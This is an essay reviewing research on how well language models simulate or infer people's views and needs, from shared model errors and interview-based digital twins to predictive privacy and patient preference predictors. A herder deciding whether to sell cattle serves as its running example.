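*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. A model represents each image or piece of text as a long list of numbers, and researchers can check which items it places close together. Huh and colleagues found that the groupings of more capable language models matched those of image models more closely, even though the language models were trained on words and the image models on pictures. The match was still far from complete. Huh and colleagues suggest that models with more tasks to solve and more capacity have fewer ways to succeed,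 and that training favours the simplest of these, so the models approach a shared statistical model of reality.

They also worked out what models would converge on in a simplified setting. For one family of training methods, the closeness of two things, a and b, depends on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

closeness(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The probabilities describe whatever data the models observe, even if those data are skewed. Suppose 1% of passages in a skewed collection mention savings, 2% mention banks and 1% mention cattle. If 0.4% mention both savings and banks, they occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict. If 0.005% mention both savings and cattle, they occur together half as often as chance would predict. Two models trained on this text would both associate savings with banks and not with cattle, which would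 be wrong for the herder. Huh and colleagues concede that larger models would still reflect the biases in their data, though they expect these models to exaggerate them less.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the numbers one text model assigns to a passage can be translated into another model's numbers, without any examples of the same passage encoded by both. That would be impossible if the models organized meaning in unrelated ways. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity tend to rise with model size even when the models don't really agree. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that models were converging in their overall structure, though they still agreed about which items were each other's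 nearest neighbours.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different reason to expect convergence in his natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone at a distance needs only a few facts about it, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks most of the world is like this. Only a small summary of any system matters far away, so very different minds should find it useful to learn the same summaries. On this view, any capable learner would pick up the concepts "cow" and "drought", whoever wrote the text.

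The hypothesis is less clearly right about concepts like "owner", which depend partly on what people in a particular place agree to. A learner might still find a summary that works across places, for instance by treating ownership as a bundle of separate rights to use, lend and sell, as anthropologists and lawyers do. But knowing the general concept isn't enough to work out which of those rights the herder has over the four cows at her cousin's.

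### When models agree and are wrong

If convergence meant that models were getting closer to the truth, a user could check one model's answer by asking several others. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this on 60 survey questions in 12 countries, using six models that were not among the leading models of 2026. It split each model's error into a part that all six shared and a part specific to that model.

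The shared error accounted for 58% of the variation in error. Asking more models cannot reveal it, because they all err in the same direction. More data of the same kind may not reveal it either, as Meng's identity showed for very large surveys. The shared error could come from common training text, similar fine-tuning or how the prompts worded the questions, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

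About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country. This suggests that the models misjudged how people in general answer a question more than they misjudged particular countries. Error that is the same everywhere cancels out when two countries are compared. If all six models put support for a policy 15 points too high in both Kenya and Japan, they still get the difference between the two countries right. Disagreement among the models was therefore a better warning sign for comparisons between countries than for single figures.

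Zerhoudi used this to correct the models. He measured the average error on each question in seven countries, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error in those five countries fell from 19 points to 13. When he instead subtracted errors measured on unrelated questions, the error rose to about 25 points.

Surveys of other groups can therefore improve the estimate for a group without survey data, assuming the models make the same mistake about that group as about the others. The remaining third of the shared error varied from country to country, and neither agreement among models nor this correction can address that part. The herder might get the same advice from all six models, to open a bank account, because they learned about savings from the same people.

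### Do models need so much data because they generalize weakly?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models need ever more data because they handle unfamiliar situations poorly. People can notice that a situation is unlike anything they have met, work out which of their ideas still apply, and keep pursuing their goal. He argues that language models largely lack this ability. They recombine what they learned from huge amounts of text, and when they fail somewhere new, engineers add data or rules to cover that case, then have to do the same for the next one.

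This would explain why models can do well on tests and still fail in unfamiliar settings, since developers know what to train for once researchers have turned a problem into a test. Armstrong's main example is the self-driving car, which still needs people to step in when something unusual happens. If he is right, each unrepresented group is another unfamiliar setting, and a model will serve that group reliably only after someone has collected data from it.

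One objection is that many patches together can make a system useful. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities with only occasional help from remote staff, and an adviser that rarely needed help would still be very useful. Another is that people also do badly in unfamiliar situations. The healthy volunteers who tried to imagine life on dialysis did not notice that they had failed to consider getting used to it. Armstrong concedes that both sides can read the record of steady improvement and repeated failure as confirming their view.

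The evidence on simulated people doesn't clearly favour either side. The Claude models succeeded on new questions about European groups, and larger Llama models that had learned from similar text had an advantage. Both results look like real generalization. But longer reasoning didn't help, which fits Armstrong's view better, because a model would have to reason to work out what is different about an unfamiliar life.

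A more direct test would be whether training a model to correct one failure reduces the need to train it on the next. Developers could train a model to ask herders who else has a claim on their animals, then check how it advises people in a fishing community who share their boats. If it asks who else has a claim on the boats without further training, it has learned something more general than a fact about livestock.

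## How much does it help when people speak for themselves?

A model that asks a fisherman who else has a claim on his boat no longer has to infer the answer. A general model that learns something from the person it is advising is a middle course between collecting data from every group and inferring whatever is missing. It could learn about the herder from self-reports, meaning what people say about themselves in interviews, surveys or conversation, even if no other herder had ever written anything. Several teams have measured how much self-reports improve a model's predictions, though mostly for Americans.

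### Two hours of conversation

The most thorough test is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2026 with a newer model). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, roughly matched to the population. Each person spoke for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions about their life story, family, health, money and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

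The researchers gave a model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the survey. They had already dropped 27 questions that nearly duplicated ones in the interview, and they never gave the model the answer it was predicting. The table shows how often two models chose the exact answer.

| What the model knew about the person | GPT-4o (2024) | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) |
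|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

The modal-answer baseline, which always guesses the sample's most common answer, scored 59.3%, so demographics helped the newer model beat it by about one percentage point. People gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, which is a more realistic target than 100%. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographics-based score and that target.

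The two columns also bear on whether better models can do without such information. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about four points in every row, while the interview added about nine points to either model. GPT-4o with an interview was more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics. (The researchers gave GPT-4o a more elaborate prompt, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The paragraph people wrote about themselves was no more useful than their demographics, although they chose what to put in it. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the newer model still scored 67.1%. Even a fifth of an interview is much longer than a paragraph, so length may explain part of the difference. People may also leave out much of what a stranger needs to know, which an interviewer's questions bring out. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, so the content of the answers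 mattered more than the way people spoke.

Data about other people did not replace data about the person whose answers were being predicted. The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. It scored 62.2% when given only each person's demographics and 75.2%, the best result in the study, when given their interviews and survey answers. This kind of fine-tuning also requires several hundred people from the same population to have answered the questions, and an unrepresented group lacks that data.

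### How a model uses what people say

For 200 participants, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 mark whether the interview contained the answer to each survey question. It marked the answer as stated in about 10% of cases and implied in another 31%. For example, one person said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which implies that they have no supervisor at work. Even on questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied, the simulations did about five points better with the interview than with demographics.

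Here a model combines a few facts about a person with general knowledge, as the optimist hopes, but that knowledge has to be true where the person lives. Someone in the United States who receives disability payments very probably has no boss. A model might just as readily infer that a woman with twenty cows is free to sell ten of them, which could be false for the herder.

Ku and colleagues found a possible case of this when they used Taiwanese voters' answers to some survey questions to predict their answers to others. Three language models, without any training on the survey, averaged 67% when predicting which party a voter thought would do most for welfare, about the same as a conventional program trained on roughly 960 other respondents. The models averaged 23% when predicting where a voter stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, while the trained program scored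 56%. The prompts included the voters' views on national identity and on how fast Taiwan should move towards either outcome, so the models had relevant facts about each person but may have lacked information about how those facts are related in Taiwan.

The researchers suspect instead that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. But if the models had hedged by choosing the middle of the scale, their predictions should have bunched together, and two of the three models gave predictions that were more spread out than the real answers. Whatever the cause, information from the person did not make up for the lack of other Taiwanese answers to learn from.

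Self-reports helped less in Turkey than in the United States. Özkan gave two models real respondents' answers to five questions about values, then used the models to predict ten of the respondents' other attitudes. This brought the predicted distributions about three points closer to the real ones, on a 100-point scale, than using demographics alone. In a separate test, one model's average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale when Özkan changed a relevant detail in the prompt, and by 1.49 when he changed an irrelevant one. So a model may change its advice after receiving new information without having identified why that information matters.

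### Which distortions shrink

Simulated people tend to be too alike and too consistent in their opinions. Park and colleagues measured how much self-reports corrected this in Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Distance between real and simulated distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
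| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

All seven distortions shrank by about half or a little more, but none disappeared. Given only demographics, the model overstated the correlation between ideology and opinion, portraying conservatives as holding nearly every conservative opinion, whereas real conservatives disagree with one another on many issues. Fine-tuning on self-reports reduced the distortions further.

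The remaining errors can be large. A researcher who used the interview-based simulations to plan an experiment would conclude that it needed 3 to 20 people per group, when detecting most of the real effects required 21 to 145.

An eighth distortion did not shrink: in games where participants decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to a stranger, the simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while guessing each game's average choice gave 0.28. The interviews rarely contained anything relevant, and the model found a basis for inferring someone's choice in only 5.5% of cases. People may also describe their values sincerely and then act differently when money is at stake. Selling cattle also involves money, so a model might predict the herder's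 opinions well and still misjudge whether she would sell.

### Do self-reports help some groups more than others?

With demographics alone, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points. Adding both survey answers and interviews reduced it to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. Interviews alone reduced it to 6.9, a change small enough to be due to chance. For race, the gap grew from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6 with interviews, although predictions improved for every racial group. The gap in how consistently racial groups repeated their own answers was about the same, at 3.7 points.

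When the model had both kinds of self-report, the education gap also narrowed from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the income gap from 3.7 to 2.6. But only 2.3% of the sample, about 24 people, had not finished high school, far below the researchers' target of 10.6%. All the participants spoke English and had the time and equipment for a two-hour online interview. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who are hard for researchers to reach. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, and the interviews are not public.

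### Digital twins that barely resemble their originals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. A digital twin is a model given detailed information about a real person so that it can imitate them. Each twin was given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers then compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

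Accuracy measures how close each twin's answers were to those of the person it was modeled on, so an answer one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Twins given all 500 of a person's answers averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographics averaged 0.746, the same model without any personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20 for twins given all 500 answers and 0.145 for those given only demographics.

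Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same, as one of their examples shows. Two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics both answer 3, while twins given full information answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point in both cases, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

The correlation of 0.20 is far lower than some that Park and colleagues report, partly because the two teams calculated different things. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. For their main correlations, Park and colleagues took one person at a time and compared that person's set of scores with the simulated set. This second kind of correlation can be high even when a model can't tell people apart. If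 nearly everyone returns a larger share of the money in one game than they give away in another, a model that predicts this pattern for everybody will match most people fairly well. In the games, simulations with demographics had a correlation of 0.56 when calculated within each person, but only 0.04 across people.

The choice of measure does not explain everything. When Park and colleagues calculated correlations across people for personality traits, the interview-based simulations still reached 0.56, compared with 0.86 for people's own repeated answers. In the games, they reached only 0.11. The self-report's relevance to the question probably matters most. The 500 answers contained a lot about personality, and they raised the twins' correlation on the question about lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555. They contained much less about topics such as algorithms that screen job applicants.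 Similarly, the couples who questioned each other improved only on the statements they had discussed.

The choice of model probably mattered less. Most of the results came from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but the researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no better method overall. Their twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people, a gap that Park and colleagues found to be smaller. For group averages, the twins were about as accurate as a random sample of ten people, which would be cheap to survey in most places, including the herder's district.

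### Can a model learn about people from what they do?

Interviews are expensive, so it would help if a model could learn the same things from records people already leave. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe people based on their film reviews, online shopping or answers to unrelated surveys. They then used those descriptions to simulate how demographic groups would answer five other surveys.

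The descriptions rarely helped. On the General Social Survey, the model misplaced 16.9% of answers when given no information about the group and 15.1% when given one trait, such as sex. It misplaced 16.9% when given descriptions based on film reviews and 16.3% when given descriptions based on shopping histories. One reason was that the model often put people in the wrong group. Predictions improved substantially when the researchers supplied the correct demographics.

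Answers to other questions in the same survey worked best, and the gains were especially large for small groups. This is encouraging for groups with little coverage, but someone still has to survey a few of their members. A herder may leave no shopping history or film reviews, and records of her cattle sales would not show which cows she declined to sell because of her cousin.

### Do models ask?

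The participants in these studies answered questions that researchers had chosen. A person using an AI model usually types a few sentences, and the model must notice what is missing. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), current models can recognize an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but they rarely ask for clarification when simply told to answer. Giving them background documents makes them even less likely to ask. Yang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), found that models silently assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time.

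Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tested a simple remedy on five models. They wrote 30 requests for advice and, for each, listed facts about the person that could matter, including a few that could make ordinary advice unsafe, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon. They then gave the models a list of six areas of a person's life, each marked as unknown: the person's body, their place in time, the consequences for them, their history, their several roles and their feelings.

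With the list, the number of relevant unknowns the models brought up rose from about two per answer to between 3.5 and 5.8. Harmful advice became less common in all five models, falling from 19% to 3.7% of answers in one of them. Giving the models some facts about the user without the list seems to have led them to assume the rest. They mentioned fewer unknowns than when given no facts, and the share of answers containing invented details rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%.

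These results are based on invented people, and another language model judged the answers. The six areas are also limited to what two researchers thought to include. For example, the list prompts a model to ask about people who depend on the user, but not about people who have a claim on her property.

A model can also notice a gap without asking a good question about it. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test on Chinese legal consultations, a specialized legal model was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at forming useful questions. A model must also stop asking at the right point. *When to Stop Asking* (2026), on medical questions, examines whether the missing information could still change the conclusion, and notes that few earlier studies tested models on this. The same test makes sense for giving advice, since a question is worth the user's time only if some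 plausible answer would change the advice.

### Do models know when they are guessing?

A model can decide when to ask only if it can roughly estimate its own uncertainty. Putting the same question to it twice reveals very little about whether it is guessing. Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations twice for 200 people, and the two runs agreed on 96% of the survey answers, while the people themselves agreed with their earlier answers 80% of the time. The simulations were right only about 69% of the time, so most of their wrong answers must have been the same in both runs.

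Asking for probabilities is a better approach in principle. For the same number of participants, Park and colleagues had the model state how likely each possible answer was. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 when the person says yes and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 when the person says no. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. The researchers compared the model's scores with those of a baseline that uses the share of the sample choosing each answer as its probabilities. A model beats that baseline only if its predictions reflect something about the person beyond how common each answer is.

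Some evidence suggests that models' guesses are more accurate when their confidence is higher. When Lee and colleagues had a model infer people's demographics from their survey answers, 81% of its high-confidence guesses were right, compared with 39% of its less confident ones. But developers can check confidence against accuracy only where they have real answers, and a model that is well calibrated for Americans might be just as confident about herders but wrong more often.

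Developers also can't count on more capable models to admit that they don't know. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, found that larger models were hardly better at declining to answer when they lacked the necessary information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average. Newer models may behave differently.

### Three questions for the herder

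The herder asked whether to sell half her herd and put the money in a bank. Her age and education would probably make little difference to the advice. Three other things could change it:

- **Does anyone else have a claim on the animals, and what would happen if she took them back?** If she has twenty cows and four are with her cousin, she could sell ten of the sixteen at home and keep her claim to the cousin's help.
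- **How quickly could she get money out of the bank?** If the nearest branch is two days away, she may need to keep some cash or a few animals that she can sell at short notice.
- **Who would control the account?** If it would be in her husband's name, or relatives could easily press her to hand over cash, the cattle may be safer for her even though drought can kill them.

A model might well ask the second question without any data from herders, because people everywhere write about access to banks. It is less likely to ask the first unless it has learned that livestock can carry obligations and applies this by default. It only needs to know that rules about loans exist and differ, because the herder can explain the local one. A good question may therefore be useful across groups whose answers differ. A developer could ask a few herders what outsiders usually get wrong and give the model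 questions about those points. Similarly, a small sample can reveal a difference in mechanism that a huge survey of other people would miss.

This still relies on people knowing what to mention. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* points out that people without a lawyer may leave out a decisive fact because they don't know it matters. The herder might not think to mention the loan either, and a vague question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" probably wouldn't bring it up.

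She may also prefer not to answer, perhaps because she shares her phone with her husband or worries that officials will tax cattle she admits to owning. The Americans who talked for two hours had given informed consent to a university study and received $60. Even for people willing to take part in research, the digital twins were less accurate on subjects where some answers look better than others.

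A model can partly get around this by making its advice conditional. It could tell her that selling half the herd makes sense if nobody else has a claim on those cows and she would not lose anyone's help by selling them. She can then check the conditions herself, without telling the model about her cousin.

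## Would accurate inference make participation unnecessary?

With conditional advice, the herder has to check the facts about her own cattle. If a model could correctly infer what she and her neighbours need, she wouldn't have to check, and asking them might seem a waste of everyone's time.

Suppose a district government can afford one new well and asks a model which of two sites the herders would prefer. The model correctly predicts that 70% would choose the northern one, the same figure a meeting would have produced. But at a meeting, the herders could also have objected that a well would draw more herds onto grass that is already thin, and said they would rather have a vet. They could have changed each other's minds, or got an official to promise publicly to maintain the pump.

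A better model might have predicted the objection too, and the officials might have learned about the vet from it. But officials can ignore a predicted objection without consequence. People who are present can dispute how the officials describe them, insist on a different question and make trouble if nobody listens.

### Speaking for someone else

The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asked whether it is ever valid to speak for other people, especially those less privileged than oneself, and by what criteria. One of her examples was Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a book fair in 1988, Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because they felt that her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed. Her books could have had that effect even if every detail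 was right. A model that describes herders accurately, at any hour and almost for free, could also give journalists and officials less reason to go and talk to herders.

Alcoff accepted that people may sometimes speak for others, since a rule against it could leave people without a voice when they most need an ally. She wanted speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, what effects their words will have, and whether they are accountable for what they say. Herders cannot hold a model accountable. They may be able to hold officials accountable for using it, but only if they know that the officials did.

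A model can also become a spokesperson without anyone intending it. Townsend and Lupin discuss cases in which an audience treats someone as speaking for a group, although neither that person nor the group accepts the role. The audience may keep doing this even when the person protests. Similarly, officials might quote a developer's simulated herders even after the developer warns that the simulations don't represent anyone.

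### What research participants would lose

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman et al., 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with AI models. Fourteen were meant to make the work faster, eight to lower costs, eight to make data more diverse, and six to protect participants. For example, one proposal was to use models to study what to say to a suicidal person, because experimenting on real people would be unethical.

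Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome practical faults such as invented facts and outdated attitudes. But they argue that replacing people would still conflict with three values, including representation and inclusion. They use "representation" to mean making people's interests present in a project and responding when those interests change, and "inclusion" to mean sharing power. Participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical project to a regulator or a newspaper. A simulated participant will not do these things, so control passes to the developers.

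The third value is understanding. Researchers interpret an answer partly by assuming that they could trade places with the person who gave it. If an alien pressed "2" on a preference scale, they could not assume this and would not know whether it preferred anything. The same objection applies to a model's answers, but it is much weaker if the model's inferences are correct, because the main danger is that researchers will draw unsound conclusions.

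The objection about inclusion does not depend on accuracy, but it is stronger when participants had more power. Someone who fills in an anonymous online survey has almost no influence over what the researchers ask or do, so she loses little if a model replaces her, whereas a village committee that can veto a project would lose a great deal. Agnew and colleagues warn that organizations often call people participants without giving them any influence. They also accept that some communities may want to give up the role, and would allow this if the communities are asked first and can keep supervising their substitutes.

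### When people would rather not be asked

Participation burdens the people whom researchers want to include. Interviews take time away from work, and the answers may harm those who gave them if the wrong people obtain them. Waiting for better data can also leave people without help. If the herder has to decide this week whether to sell cattle before a drought gets worse, a survey of her district next year won't help her.

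Some communities refuse data collection altogether. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, support their right to do so. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over how others collect and use it. They might therefore decline to contribute to a model's training data, even if the model then serves them less well.

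Calls for more data can also promise too much. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), the disability scholar Philippa Duell-Piening notes that people use "AI bias" for at least three different problems:

- A system gives inaccurate or discriminatory results for some groups.
- It repeats stereotypes or stigma.
- The people using it favour a computer's recommendation over other evidence.

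She argues that representative data mainly addresses the first problem, and may do little to solve it. Disability depends on the barriers around a person as well as on her impairment, so people with the same diagnosis can need different things. Many subgroups are also so small that a program may treat their members as outliers, and others can easily identify them. A migration background, a sexual orientation and a disability may together identify one person, even without her name.

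Duell-Piening may underestimate what better data can do. There is evidence that simulated members of some groups resemble outsiders' imitations of those groups, so more text by disabled people could also weaken stereotypes. In image recognition, more representative photographs narrowed the gap between regions. However, a photograph of a stove reveals less about its owner than a medical record does.

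Her third problem matters most if a model's inferences are accurate. Officials would have good reason to trust a model that was right about 95% of disabled people. They might then be less willing to listen when someone in the other 5% said the model was wrong about her.

### Inferring what people chose not to say

Accurate inference would let a model serve people who decline to provide data, but it can also defeat the purpose of declining. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls the interest at stake predictive privacy. In his view, predicting sensitive facts about a person from data that other people disclosed can violate her privacy if it is done without her knowledge or against her will.

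Suppose 2% of women in a district have a stigmatized illness. Several thousand volunteers share their medical records and phone use with a company, which finds that 60% of the women with a certain pattern of calls have the illness. Another woman has the same pattern and has never told anyone about her health. The company can now infer that she is thirty times as likely to be ill as the average woman in the district. She did not agree to this, and the volunteers could not agree on her behalf. If a lender sees the prediction and refuses her a loan, she has lost her privacy or, if she is one of the 40% who don't have the illness, a loan she should have had.

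Communities face the same difficulty. If a people refuses a survey under the CARE principles, a statistician can still estimate its answers from those of its neighbours. Refusing therefore gives less protection as these methods improve.

Doctors, teachers and friends constantly make inferences about people, so it would be absurd to treat every inference as an intrusion. The herder would probably be glad if a model inferred that relatives might have a claim on her cows and adjusted its advice to her. She could reasonably object if it passed the same inference to a bank deciding whether to accept her cattle as security for a loan. The inference serves her when it is used to advise her, and she can correct it, but she may never find out that the bank received it.

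### Patients who cannot be asked

In the cases so far, someone could have asked the people concerned, but doctors often have to make decisions for patients whom nobody can ask. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffers severe brain damage after her heart stops. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

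Relatives who try to choose the treatment a patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment, often choose wrongly, and many find the responsibility distressing. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that large surveys would record people's backgrounds, attitudes and experiences, and the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient would most likely want, based on the answers of people like her.

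In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built what they call the first proof of concept for a patient preference predictor, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which they describe as similar to or better than typical estimates for relatives. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common answer. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no such predictor had entered real clinical use 18 years after the original proposal.

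Critics object that such a predictor relies on the wrong evidence. If most young women with S's background would refuse artificial feeding, it will predict that she would too, whatever she believed. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. It might predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not. Earp and colleagues reply to critics of this idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

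Some critics argue that respecting a patient means appreciating her reasons, which a program cannot do. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives don't always know her reasons either. If a man once told his daughter that he would never want a certain treatment, her report is useful even if he never explained why. A model might also find an email in which he did explain, and his family could then judge how much weight to give it.

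Other critics doubt the data because people's social media posts show the life they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their future care with a doctor or their family. They suggest using interviews or questionnaires alongside posts or instead of them.

A third objection, which would apply even to a perfect predictor, is that people can have preferences about how others reach a decision as well as about the decision itself. Someone might hate the idea of a program reading her emails, even if it would find the right answer there. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary wherever possible and let people choose which data it uses. This is a good reply, but it depends on asking people while they can still answer. For patients whom nobody asked, Earp and colleagues list options ranging from getting a relative's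 consent to proceeding without consent, and in their 2024 paper they decline to choose between them.

Predictions are also hard to check, because the patient may die or recover with different wishes. Tests on hypothetical cases help only partly, since people may choose differently when they are really ill.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have chosen and the claim that this choice should decide the matter. A model can help only with the question, so even a correct prediction would leave the moral claim unsettled. Some patients care more about sparing their family distress than about having their own choice followed, or want their family to decide. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients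 want. This suggests that many people would accept a more accurate method, but researchers learned this by asking patients.

The case for inference is strongest for patients like S, because without a model somebody else would have to guess. It does not extend to the herder, who can speak for herself. Personalized predictors would also work least well for people who have written little, and population-based predictors for people whom surveys miss. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the predictor draft a person's instructions in advance, so that she can correct them while she is still well.

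### Should a model represent absent groups?

Some people propose using generative AI to bring the views of under-represented groups into political and business decisions. Mills and Sætra examine this idea for decisions about sustainable development. They criticize it but see some uses for it, depending on why a group is absent.

Decision-makers sometimes overlook a group. A minister planning charging points for electric cars may not think of the communities near the mines that supply the metals. An accurate model could help by bringing them to her attention, if she would then take their views seriously. The model could also summarize more reports and public comments than her staff have time to read.

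In other cases, decision-makers know about a group and oppose what it wants, or don't want to pay for it. More information, however accurate, will not change their minds. Mills and Sætra mention a study in which police officers tended to follow an AI system's recommendations only when these matched what they already wanted to do. A simulated consultation could even make the group's position worse, because a minister could cite it as proof that she had listened.

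Mills and Sætra recommend inviting the group itself to take part where possible, and they think a model would probably be unacceptable as a replacement for voters in an election. But some decisions are urgent, some groups cannot respond to a public consultation, and others are hostile to the body consulting them, as opponents of vaccination may be to a health agency. In such cases, a model's account of their views may be better than none. However, a group whose views are considered in this way still hasn't taken part, and it might regard the decision as one that others made without it.

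The same technology could help groups represent themselves. An Indigenous community that opposes an oil company usually can't afford as many experts as the company can, but a model could help it prepare evidence and put its case in language officials are used to. Mills and Sætra also suggest that a group could train its own model to represent its median view, instead of relying on a delegate who may have private motives. If the group controlled the model, its members could correct or withdraw it, which they could not do with a ministry's simulation.

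A median can still leave out a minority within the group, such as herders who own all their animals outright and would welcome a bank. The group's views may also change. Mills and Sætra give the example of people who object to oil drilling and are then evicted from their land after the company gets its licence. Their objections would probably change after the eviction, but a model trained before it would keep presenting the old ones until somebody asked the people again.
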